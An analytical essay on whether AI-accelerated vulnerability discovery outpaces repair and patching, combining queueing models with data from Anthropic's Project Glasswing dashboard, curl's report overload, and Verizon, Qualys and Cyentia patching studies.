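When software has many undiscovered flaws, a smaller speed-up in finding them is enough for reports to outpace repairs. Maintainers of neglected old code are therefore the most likely to fall behind when better tools arrive, even if they have kept up with reports for years.

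Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year to a product, each flaw takes an average of 10 years to find, and every one needs repair. If flaws leave the pool only by being found, the pool settles at 1,000, because a tenth of them are found each year, which matches the 100 added. A team that can repair 120 flaws a year can keep up. But its critical speed-up is only 1.2, so it would fall behind if tools found flaws 25% faster.

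Now suppose AI cuts the average time to find a flaw from 10 years to one. Arrivals jump to 1,000 a year and then decline as the pool drains. After t years they are:

arrivals per year = 100 + 900e^(−t)

The number of new flaws arriving falls to about 430 a year after one year and 145 a year after three. By then the surge is nearly over and the team has received almost all of the 900 extra flaws, but it has only 20 repairs a year to spare, so clearing the backlog takes 900/20 = 45 years. A team that could repair 240 flaws a year would have 140 repairs to spare and would clear it in a little over six years.

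| Average time to find a flaw | Arrivals at first, per year | Peak backlog, capacity 120 | Years to clear, capacity 120 | Peak backlog, capacity 240 | Years to clear, capacity 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 200 | 240 | 25 | none | none |
| 1 year | 1,000 | 800 | 45 | 500 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 year | 10,000 | 980 | 50 | 920 | 7.1 |

Beyond a certain point, faster discovery makes little difference. Making AI ten times faster again, so that it finds a flaw in about five weeks, adds only five years to the 45. A flaw that has been found moves from the latent pool to the backlog, but it stays in the software until it is repaired. The total number of flaws, found and unfound, falls only when repairs outnumber newly created flaws. With capacity for 120 repairs a year, the total falls by 20 a year as long as there is a backlog, regardless of how fast flaws are found.

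Faster discovery still helps the team in one way, by putting its spare repair capacity to use. Before the speed-up, the team repaired only 100 flaws a year because nobody brought it more, and the total stayed at 1,000. But now 800 previously unknown flaws are waiting for repair at once, and attackers may know about some of them.

In the long run, arrivals of newly found flaws return to 100 a year however much AI speeds up the search, because people can't keep finding flaws faster than programmers create them. Faghani calls this lower limit a persistent arrival floor and distinguishes it from the transient shock of draining an old pool. A team will eventually catch up if its repair capacity is above the floor, but never if it is below, and a slower AI would only postpone the problem.

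### Whether pools run dry

All this assumes that finding flaws leaves fewer to find, which security researchers were debating long before AI. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla studied several operating systems and found no clear evidence that the rate of flaw discovery was falling. If the supply is practically unlimited, removing one flaw barely reduces an attacker's chance of finding another, while publishing it exposes everyone who hasn't yet patched. Rescorla concluded that the benefits of searching for flaws were hard to demonstrate.

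Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter disagreed in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of OpenBSD over seven and a half years. They separated flaws in the original code from flaws in code added later, which matters because new flaws can hide a decline in old ones. Reports of flaws in the original code showed a statistically significant but slow decline. Half of the original flaws found during the study period took at least 2.6 years to find.

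The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found complicates that result, because it is about as old as the code in the study. If every flaw were equally easy to find and people found half of the remaining ones every 2.6 years, only about one in 1,300 would last that long. A better explanation is that some flaws are harder to find than others. People found the easier ones first, so the rate of discovery fell while the harder ones remained. Ozment and Schechter measured the depletion only of flaws that researchers of their time could find, and a more capable searcher can find more.

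Dontje and her co-author, Yves Younan, expect AI discoveries to level off too. They cite the history of format-string flaws, which let an attacker abuse the instructions a program uses to lay out text. Hinton (2026) recounts in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that researchers recognised these flaws as a new class in 2000, and that discoveries rose until 2005 and then declined. Talos says that AI is working through decades of old code and has so far found only known types of flaw.

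The comparison is encouraging but limited. Format-string flaws are a narrow class that programmers can learn to avoid, and automatic checks can spot many of them, but AI is finding many kinds of flaws at once. AI is also getting better at finding them, whereas the format-string decline began once a particular technique had become familiar.

Linux may offer an early sign of whether the surge will end. In a March discussion on the Linux news site LWN, a developer suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than others were writing them, so the reports might be clearing a long backlog. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, agreed, but thought this would continue only if developers examined new code as closely before accepting it. By November, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, thought the worst might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's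 AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Torvalds sees the work arriving at one very large project, so his impression is some evidence. But the overall CVE total was still accelerating that month, and Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said in October that he knew of more serious flaws in critical software. He expected "busy months ahead", although he thought clearing out long-hidden flaws could eventually benefit the industry.

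The number of flaws found each year isn't enough to show whether the surge will end. A thousand discoveries a year could come from a pool of 1,000 flaws that each take a year to find on average, or from a pool of 10,000 that each take ten. With no new flaws, the first pool would shrink by 63% in a year and the second by only 10%. Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, quotes a post on X estimating that the current pace would add about 100,000 flaws this year and raise the all-time total by about 26%. Even if that estimate is right, the total includes only flaws already found, and nobody knows how many remain.

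Overlapping discoveries would be more informative. Suppose two teams independently search the same program, and one finds 60 flaws and the other 50, with 30 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it has also found half of all the flaws, there are about 100 in total, and the two teams have missed 20. Biologists estimate fish populations similarly. The duplicate reports that curl receives could therefore mean that it has few undiscovered flaws left. But many of them come from people using the same AI tools, which will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, so this method would underestimate the total.

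### What could refill the pool

AI also writes code, and some of it has flaws. Researchers traced 6 CVEs published in January 2026 directly to AI-generated code, then 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup*, a newsletter that cites the Cloud Security Alliance. The March figure is less than 1% of a month's CVEs, but it is probably an undercount, since few programs record which lines an AI wrote and flaws in new code take time to be found. The series is too short and the attribution too uncertain to show how fast AI is adding flaws overall.

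The amount of new code is growing in some places. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports that Linux developers made a record 19,671 changes for version 7.4. The source code now has more than 41 million lines. Many of the changes in version 7.4 may be repairs, since each fix counts as a change and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters* describes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed" by newly found flaws. A repair can introduce a new flaw, but repairs usually remove more flaws than they add.

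A small rise in the number of flaws created each year can greatly delay a team with little spare repair capacity. In the worked case, if AI-written code raised that number from 100 to 115, a team that can repair 120 flaws a year would need about 177 years to clear its backlog instead of 45. If the number rose above 120, the team would never finish. A team that can repair 240 a year would need only about seven years instead of six with the same rise from 100 to 115.

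AI could also catch flaws before release, as Talos expects. If that cut new flaws to 50 a year, the smaller team would clear its backlog in about 14 years. If the team could instead repair 50 more flaws a year, it would take about 13. Preventing a flaw helps nearly as much as being able to repair one more, and it spares everyone who runs the software from installing another patch.

Even if programmers create no extra flaws, stronger models can increase the number of findable flaws, because they detect harder ones that earlier models missed. Suppose that two years into the surge, a new model can find another 900 old flaws, again with an average wait of a year before each is found. The team with a capacity of 240 is just past its peak backlog of 500 when this second wave begins. It now needs about 13 years in all to catch up, and the smaller team needs 90. Such waves must eventually end because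 the number of old flaws is finite. But while models are improving every few months, a fall in arrivals may only mean that the current models have found what they can.

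## How fast vendors and maintainers can check and repair flaws

Repair capacity is harder to measure than the number of flaws found, because few companies or projects publish how many reports they have waiting. Project Glasswing is the main exception. For its open-source part, Anthropic publishes a count at each stage, from a model flagging a possible flaw to the release of a patch. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of those counts, points out that they exclude flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

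### The pipeline in May 2026

Anthropic counts its findings in two easily confused ways, one covering flaws of every severity and the other only those rated high or critical. Its progress update of 22 May 2026 gave the high and critical figures, and the dashboard launched with it gave most of the figures for all severities.

| Stage, 22 May 2026 | High or critical severity | All severities |
|---|---|---|
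| Candidates from the model | 6,202 | 23,019 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | – |
| Found to be real | 1,587 | – |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 |

The high and critical column starts with findings that the model rated high or critical, but reviewers later lowered many of those ratings. Of the 1,587 findings that proved real, 1,094 were still rated high or critical after review.

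Work was piling up at every step. Reviewers had checked 28% of the candidate flaws rated high or critical. At that severity, 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported to maintainers. Maintainers had been told about 530 others and had patched 14% of them.

Maintainers had patched only 22 of the roughly 1,070 milder flaws, or 2%. They may have repaired the severe ones first. Many of the milder reports may also still have been waiting for triage, because Anthropic had sent about nine in ten of them unchecked after some maintainers asked for everything it had found.

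Maintainers had patched 6% of the flaws they had been told about. Dividing the patches by all the candidates gives 0.4%, but that includes flaws nobody had told maintainers about, which they couldn't repair.

### Why the patched share was so low

Even the 6% figure makes repair look slower than it was. Anthropic published these figures early in the 90-day disclosure window and expected many more patches to follow. It also uses Claude to search for patches that maintainers release unannounced, and thinks it probably misses some. But it conceded that part of the shortfall was real, because its reports were adding work to projects that already had too much.

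Anthropic also wrote that a high- or critical-severity flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. This is hard to reconcile with the other data unless the average covers only finished repairs. By Little's law, a backlog of 455 unpatched flaws that stay open for two weeks on average would imply about 228 new reports a week. At that rate, Anthropic would have sent all 530 reports in just over two weeks, yet some of its findings already had patches in early April.

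Averaging only finished repairs makes repair look faster than it is, because the average leaves out flaws that are still open. Suppose ten flaws arrive on the same day, maintainers patch two of them after two weeks, and the other eight are still open at week six. The average finished repair took two weeks, but the average wait across all ten flaws is already more than five weeks and still rising.

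### Progress by November

The latest figures, from 2 November, cover flaws of all severities. By then Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of those reports and released patches for 629.

The patched share of reported flaws had therefore doubled to 12%. The disclosure window no longer explains why the share was so low, because every report sent by 22 May had passed the 90-day mark by late August. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 early reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them in more than five months. The true share must be lower because some patches were for later reports, though counting patches that Anthropic missed would raise it, as would removing early reports that Anthropic has since withdrawn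 or marked as duplicates.

Maintainers patched about 23 Anthropic-reported flaws a week between May and November. The pace was similar before and after early September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches. Anthropic sent about 150 reports a week over the whole period, with most of the increase in reports coming in the autumn. The steady pace of patching would fit maintainers working at capacity. It could also mean that they looked at the newer reports, most of them unchecked, and decided that they could wait.

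At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports without a known patch, even if Anthropic sent no more. This is only a rough indication of the load, because the reports are spread over hundreds of projects, each with its own queue, and some need no repair.

Human review is also no longer the only step that delays reports. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 to maintainers through the human-review route. Some of the others were already known, and many still needed to be reported.

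### Doubts about the figures

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it "weird" that, according to the May figures, maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and he thought there was "something fishy about the data". He mainly objected that Anthropic released few details and expected people to trust it.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Anthropic partly compensates by keeping a public ledger with one entry per finding. Each entry contains a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description of the flaw. When Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed since the entry was made, but this doesn't show whether the flaw is real or serious.

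Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has audited the ledger several times. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 217 fixed flaws against 37,966 findings, with only 15 fixes added since early September, and calls this "a staggering failure". Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment by 11 November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic's published definitions address some of Garrity's criticisms but not all.

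The ledger marks 217 entries as fixed, whereas the dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. The ledger's figure is probably too low, since it is less than half the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, although some of those may come from work outside the ledger. Nobody has explained the gap between the ledger and the dashboard. Garrity (2026) had already noticed it in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. A delay in publishing details doesn't easily explain it, because all 421 of those patches would have passed the usual 45-day delay by November.

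Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a duplicate in the ledger is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The rise in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 in two months is therefore weak evidence for Garrity's view that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. His concern does have some support from the 18 flaws he found that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

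Duplicates still burdened maintainers. Poireault reports that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports by October. In November it revised that count down to 3,225, mainly because many reports duplicated its other findings. So perhaps a third of the unchecked reports described a flaw that Anthropic was also reporting separately.

Garrity also questions Anthropic's true positive rate, the share of reviewed findings that turn out to be real, which was 94.2% in November. The rate covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have reviewed. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. A high rate therefore means that the model mostly describes genuine bugs, though maintainers may not regard them as security flaws.

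Maintainers often judge severity differently too. The outside firms gave 88% of the findings exactly the same rating as Claude. But among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The firms and Garrity looked at different sets of flaws, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that maintainers have to reassess severity even after a professional review.

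### Companies that repair their own code

Repair has gone much faster where the people searching for flaws also control the code. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for one release of its browser, Firefox 150, while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's own code and proposes repairs, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That is about 700 a week, or 30 times the rate at which open-source maintainers have patched Anthropic's findings.

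The comparison favors the companies because each customer chooses what to scan and what is worth fixing, so there is no backlog of unwanted reports to set against the 2,100. Anthropic also doesn't say how many companies contributed to that total, how serious the flaws were, or how many others they found and didn't fix.

Even so, a large gap is unsurprising. Anthropic attributes most of it to ownership, since open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and must go through coordinated disclosure. A company's engineers don't need to find out who to contact, write a report for strangers or wait for a reply. They know which parts of their program an attacker can reach, so they can judge severity faster. They are paid to do the work, and many have automated tests that quickly show whether a repair has broken something else.

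Firefox helps separate these explanations because it is also open source, so public code evidently doesn't prevent fast repair. But Mozilla has paid staff, while a volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings does not, even though both can decide when to release.

Reports from outsiders can also lead to quick repairs. KIberblick, which runs a small AI-assisted search, says that 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported to 15 open-source projects now have fixes. That is eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's average of seven and a half, although Anthropic's reports are spread unevenly and some projects receive dozens at once. KIberblick attributes its fix rate to checking every finding and attaching proof before a maintainer sees it. This is weak evidence that checking made the difference, because KIberblick is judging its own service, and its reports may have been older or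 its projects better staffed.

### Overload at curl

Daniel Stenberg's accounts of curl are the most detailed public description of a project under this kind of load. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, wrote that curl was receiving three or four security reports a week in September 2025 and that seven experienced maintainers handled them. At a peak in October 2026, about 10 a day arrived over one weekend and the days that followed, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The Atlantic Council cites Stenberg as saying that the rate of reports had doubled over a year.

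The curl project published 24 vulnerabilities with its 14 October release, its most ever in one release cycle, though the cycle was two weeks shorter than usual. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, writes that he then had to carry the repairs back to three older versions, which took 55 separate patches. To get the release out, the team stopped work on pending reports for a few days. Two days after the release it had five more confirmed vulnerabilities, and by 24 October it had thirteen.

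At curl, the same few people triage reports and repair flaws, whereas queueing models usually include separate capacities for the two tasks. Assessing reports takes time away from writing patches, so a surge of reports can slow repair even if few of them require a patch.

In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded and that the project had to act to survive. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess or repair them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, so the change affects nearly all reports. Stenberg accepts that each report will take as much work as before and that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, but he hopes more people will share the work.

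The curl team considered dismissing all low-severity reports. It decided against this because the CVE system allows appeals, so if the team refuses to assign a CVE number to a genuine flaw, someone else will.

Linux's maintainers are under similar strain, and elsewhere the capacity to repair flaws may shrink. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl supports, have announced that they will stop working on it in April 2027. Stenberg thinks a new team is unlikely to appear in time, though he doesn't connect the maintainers' decision with AI reports.

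### What minor reports cost

On 5 November curl received 45 reports in a single email from OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic had launched the month before. Projects that sign up get the model's findings without human review. Anthropic's model rated 44 of the findings low and one medium. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
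| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The report that was completely wrong recommended removing code that was correct. Following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

These verdicts help to reconcile Anthropic's figures with its critics'. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, close to Anthropic's 94.2%. Only 11% described a vulnerability by curl's standards, which the project recently tightened. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but far too often label a bug a vulnerability. Users have never run into many of the problems.

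The more serious findings seem to be more reliable. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that penetration testers, who are paid to try to break into systems, checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine duplicates and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's unreviewed reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, especially when they included a working exploit that an engineer could run at once.

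Triage takes time whether or not a report proves to be a vulnerability, so a lower share of real vulnerabilities means more work for each one confirmed. If assessing a report takes h hours and a share p of reports are vulnerabilities, maintainers spend h/p hours on triage per confirmed vulnerability. At four hours a report, that is about 5 hours if p is 88%, as in the penetration testers' sample, and about 36 hours if p is 11%, as at curl. Some of the extra time is still useful because triage also identifies ordinary bugs worth fixing, though a volunteer might not choose to fix them during a surge.

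Invented reports used to be a bigger nuisance than accurate ones. In April, *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, warned that non-experts could now produce convincing but invalid reports with very little effort. At curl, such reports have practically disappeared since the spring, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026). Accurate reports are harder to deal with in one respect, because maintainers can't reject them at a glance. They also often run to hundreds of lines.

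OSS Scanner shifts this checking from Anthropic to the projects. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Sending reports straight to maintainers gets serious flaws to them sooner, but it also gives the rest of the backlog to people who may have less time than Anthropic's reviewers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* therefore recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified high and critical reports. Unchecked findings carry no 90-day deadline, and a project can pause them. Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial.

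### Repairs written by AI

AI that finds flaws in bulk might also repair them in bulk, but people still did most of the repair work at curl. Many of curl's 45 reports came with a suggested patch. Stenberg found some of these patches almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and then write the repair. The team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems within 13 days, so a committed project can repair minor bugs quickly.

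A suggested patch saves time only if it is right often enough. Suppose that writing a repair by hand takes w hours, that reviewing an AI-written one takes r hours, and that a share a of the AI's patches are usable. When a patch is unusable, the maintainer has to write the repair anyway, so the average time per repair is:

r + (1 − a)w

AI patches save maintainers time only if the fraction that are usable is greater than the time needed to review a patch divided by the time needed to write one. If writing takes four hours and reviewing takes one, more than a quarter of the AI patches must be usable. If 80% are usable, and maintainers review every AI patch and write their own when it fails, the average repair takes 1.8 hours instead of four.

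That would more than double the number of repairs a team could write, but it would help much less if the team also had to assess the reports. If assessment takes eight hours per flaw, the total falls from 12 hours to 9.8, and the team can handle about 22% more flaws. Even perfect patches that needed no review would raise its output by only half. For a project like curl, where deciding what a report means usually takes longer than the repair, AI may add more capacity by helping with assessment. Stenberg says AI-written reports now often include a good demonstration of the problem, which reporters used to find very hard to produce.

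Patches from strangers can take more time than they save. Stenberg saw a steep rise in AI-assisted proposed changes to curl in the month or so before 24 October. Their quality was uneven, and he suspects that some contributors did not understand what they were submitting. The project now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.

Repairs can also be incomplete. As soon as curl announces a set of fixes, many researchers run AI tools over them to look for omissions and similar mistakes in nearby code, then report what they find to the team. Running the same tools before a release would catch some of these gaps earlier, and Stenberg hopes that handling minor flaws in public will encourage outsiders to check the fixes before release.

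The 2,100 patches from Claude Security are the best evidence that AI can speed up repair on a large scale. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a user opening the model's instructions for a patch in a coding tool and working through the repair, so a person is still involved. The total counts only patches that customers completed. It doesn't show how many suggestions they rejected, how long they spent on review or how many repairs later failed. These customers had asked for the scan and knew the code, so they could probably review a patch much faster than a volunteer who receives 45 reports in one email.

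## How fast organisations can install patches

There is better data on how fast organisations install patches than on how fast developers write them, because companies that sell vulnerability scanners record which flaws each customer's machines have and when each flaw disappears. These records cover only the scanner companies' customers, which probably maintain their machines better than most organisations do.

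### Counting the flaws that stay open

An average that counts only completed installations makes installation look faster than it is, just as it does for repair. Analysts can avoid this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. A vulnerability instance (one flaw on one machine) "survives" until someone fixes it.

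Suppose a scanner has found 100 instances, and the organisation patched 20 of them within a month of finding them, so 80% were still open after the first month. The scanner found 40 of the remaining 80 only a month ago, so there is no data yet on their second month. The organisation patched 10 of the other 40 in their second month, leaving 75% of them open. The estimated share still open after two months is therefore 80% × 75% = 60%. The 40 recent instances count only towards the first month's figure.

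### One open flaw in ten

Several years before the AI surge, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 3* used survival analysis to measure how quickly nearly 300 organisations fixed software flaws. All were customers of Kenna Security, which commissioned the study. The organisations took 26 days to close a quarter of their flaws, 100 days to close half and 392 days to close three-quarters.

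The study also compared how many flaws each firm had open in an average month with how many it closed. A typical firm of any size closed about one in ten. The number closed rose roughly in proportion to the number open, which explained 93% of the variation between firms on a logarithmic scale. Later data from the same line of research put the typical monthly share nearer 15%. The 50 top performers, chosen because they fixed most of their exploited flaws and fixed them quickly, closed just under one in four.

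Fixing one in ten flaws a month was often too slow even for the most dangerous ones. The backlog of exploited flaws was growing at about half the firms, holding steady at a sixth and shrinking at a third. The study counted a flaw as exploited if attack code for it was public, so this group is much broader than the KEV list.

If firms closed a tenth of their open flaws each month, whatever the flaws' age, half of any group would still be open after six and a half months, about twice the measured 100 days. The two results are compatible because firms close flaws more slowly as the flaws get older. The survival figures imply that firms closed about 28% of new flaws in the first 30 days, then about 15% of the remainder every 30 days until day 100, and only 7% every 30 days after that. Old flaws make up much of the backlog, which lowers the overall share closed each month. In a surge, firms will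 patch some of the new flaws quickly, and the rest will join the older flaws that get patched slowly.

### The slowdown in 2025

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents, found that organisations had become slower at patching flaws on the KEV list. They fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. They partly fixed another 58% and did not fix the remaining 16%, as Blizine (2026) reported. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

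CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the median number of KEV flaws an organisation had to patch also rose from 11 to 16, in a study of more than 13,000 organisations. Fully fixing 38% of 11 flaws or 26% of 16 means fixing about 4.2 in either case. Multiplying a median by an overall share is crude, but the result is what one would expect if a typical organisation could fully fix only about four of these flaws a year, however many it had.

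The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with scanner records of KEV flaws and published a longer analysis, *The Broken Physics of Remediation*. The records count each instance of a flaw separately.

| Year to the end of October | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KEV instances recorded | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Closed by the end of observation | 285.1 million | 480.2 million |
| Closed before CISA listed the flaw | 49.0 million | 63.7 million |
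| Still open 28 days after listing | 27% | 35% |
| Still open 7 days after detection | 58% | 60% |
| Median days from detection to closure | 9 | 9 |

Vulnerability instances rose by 78%, but the number that organisations closed before CISA listed the vulnerability rose by only 30%. Writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi says that defenders worked as fast as before but the workload grew beyond their capacity. He also reports Verizon's suggestion that the data may be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast any process can run if it depends on human triage, approvals and scheduled maintenance.

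The steady nine-day median is weak evidence that organisations didn't slow down, because it leaves out every instance that is still open. A median that includes them, estimated by interpolating between the weekly points on the survival curve, rose from about 12 days to about 17, counted from the date of CISA's listing. Verizon's figure of 43 days is longer still because a full fix isn't complete until the last machine is patched.

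If patching has a "speed of light", it limits the share of instances that organisations can close quickly, not the number. When the number of instances grew by 78%, the share closed within a week of detection fell only from 42% to 40%, so organisations closed about 70% more instances in that time. If they could close only a fixed number in the first week, the share would have fallen to about 23%. The year before, the number of instances had grown even faster, by 145%, and organisations closed a larger share at every milestone.

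Much of the added delay in patching in 2025 came before the week in which organisations were supposed to respond. On the day CISA listed a flaw, 86% of instances were still open, up from 80% the year before. The share still open a week later rose by 8.1 percentage points, and the higher starting level accounts for 5.4 of them. Qualys believes organisations were too busy to patch early, and it may be right. But the figures would also have risen, with no loss of capacity, if CISA had listed flaws sooner after disclosure, because organisations would have had less time to patch before listing.

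Qualys sells automated patching and uses the results to argue for it. Its records are still useful because they cover the same kind of work over several years. However, more customers joined over that period, bringing more flaws and more staff to fix them.

### Few measurements from the 2026 surge

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the slowdown in Verizon's data came before the surge in AI-found flaws. The data therefore show that many organisations were already struggling to patch when the surge began, but not how they coped with it.

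The credit-rating company Moody's found that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws with known exploitation and 107 days for others, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The Moody's report appeared in October 2026 but used February data covering flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so it too mostly describes the period before the surge.

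The best figure from the surge itself comes from Microsoft, which found that fewer than half of a sample of business devices had installed an update two weeks after its release, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026). This may be no slower than before the surge. In the Cyentia study, firms had closed a quarter of their Microsoft flaws after 14 days and took 37 days to close half. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a share of devices and the other a share of flaw instances, and "fewer than half" could mean 49% or 20%. No public series yet follows the same organisations from before April 2026 into the autumn.

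Chainguard, which sells software components with known flaws already fixed, surveyed 1,300 security managers for a report published in October. Of these, 54% thought that within a year AI would routinely find flaws faster than people could fix them, according to *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (The IT Nerd, 2026). The managers may have good reasons to worry, but Chainguard benefits from that worry, and their forecast doesn't measure how fast anyone is patching.

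### A fixed share or a fixed number

With so little data from 2026, any forecast of the installation backlog depends on how organisations respond to a heavier load. The fluid model of a surge assumed that a team can complete a fixed number of flaws a week. The Cyentia result suggests a different rule, in which organisations close a fixed share, c, of whatever is open:

change in backlog per month = λ − c × backlog

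If an organisation closes a fixed fraction c of its open flaws in each period and λ new ones arrive, the backlog levels off at λ/c. By Little's law, the average wait is then 1/c periods. Doubling arrivals therefore eventually doubles the backlog but doesn't lengthen the average wait. If the organisation can instead close only a fixed number of flaws per period, and doubling pushes arrivals above that number, both the backlog and the wait grow without limit.

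Scheduling can produce a fixed share even as the number of patches grows. If a company restarts its servers once a month, each patch waits for the next restart, however many others there are. Most of the delay is then spent waiting rather than doing the work, so more patches don't lengthen it until there are too many for staff to fit into one restart.

The Cyentia data compare different firms, and a firm with ten times as many open flaws usually has more machines and more people to look after them. The data therefore can't show that a firm whose open flaws suddenly multiply by ten would close ten times as many with the same staff.

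The Qualys records are closer to the right test because they show what happened as the load grew. Elasticity is roughly the percentage by which closures rise when the load rises by 1%. It is 1 if organisations close a fixed share of the load and 0 if they close a fixed number. The elasticity was about 0.45 for closures before CISA's listing. For all closures it was about 0.9, close to a fixed share.

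Factors other than capacity affect both estimates. The 0.45 estimate depends partly on when CISA lists flaws. The 0.9 estimate was almost certain to be high. Organisations eventually closed more than 90% of the instances in both years, so closures had to grow about as fast as arrivals.

The difference between them would matter a great deal in a long surge. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 open instances, with 1,000 arriving and 1,000 closed each month, and arrivals then double for good. If monthly closures respond to the size of the backlog with the elasticities below, the results are:

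| Elasticity of closures | Backlog after 1 year | Backlog after 5 years | Average wait in the end, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed share) | 17,000 | 20,000 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 17,400 | 21,500 | 10.8 |
| 0.45 | 19,600 | 37,100 | 23.3 |
| 0 (fixed number) | 22,000 | 70,000 | no limit |

If the elasticity is ε, doubling the arrivals multiplies the eventual wait by 2^(1/ε − 1). The wait grows by 8% when ε is 0.9 and more than doubles when ε is 0.45.

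After one year, though, the largest backlog in the table is only about 30% bigger than the smallest. Differences between organisations, and changes in which ones a scanner company covers, could easily hide a gap that small. The surge in AI-found flaws is about eight months old, so even good data might not yet show which rule applies.

In Verizon's figures, the number of flaw instances closed nearly kept up with the load, but the number of flaws that a typical organisation fully fixed stayed at about four each year. Both could be true if automatic updates reach most machines however many flaws there are, while the last few machines need individual attention. Automatic updates would then close a roughly constant share of instances, while the individual work would finish a roughly constant number of flaws. This explanation fits both sets of data, but nobody has tested it on the same organisations.

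An intruder often needs only one vulnerable machine, so patching 95% of an organisation's instances reduces its risk by much less than 95%.

### Why output is not capacity

When organisations have spare capacity, the number of flaws they close depends on demand. A rise in closures therefore doesn't show that their capacity grew, because they may already have been able to close more. Similarly, an organisation that closes 10% of its flaws a month may be unable to close more, or it may have decided that the other 90% can wait.

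Many organisations choose to delay patching. In the Chainguard survey, 66% of security leaders at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they knowingly leave high- or critical-severity flaws unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies with less than $250 million. The IT Nerd reports that the large companies' main reasons were disruption to operations (48%) and competing revenue priorities (46%). Among smaller companies, 59% mentioned difficulty in testing patches. Of these reasons, only difficulty in testing is clearly a shortage of capacity. The other two reflect a choice to put operations or revenue first, and an organisation might choose differently if it thought an attack was likely.

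Firms can also patch faster when a flaw worries them. In a Cyentia Institute study, firms closed half of the flaws with known exploits within 63 days, and half of those without within 111 days. They may have done this by making other flaws wait, in which case the difference doesn't show that they could patch more flaws overall.

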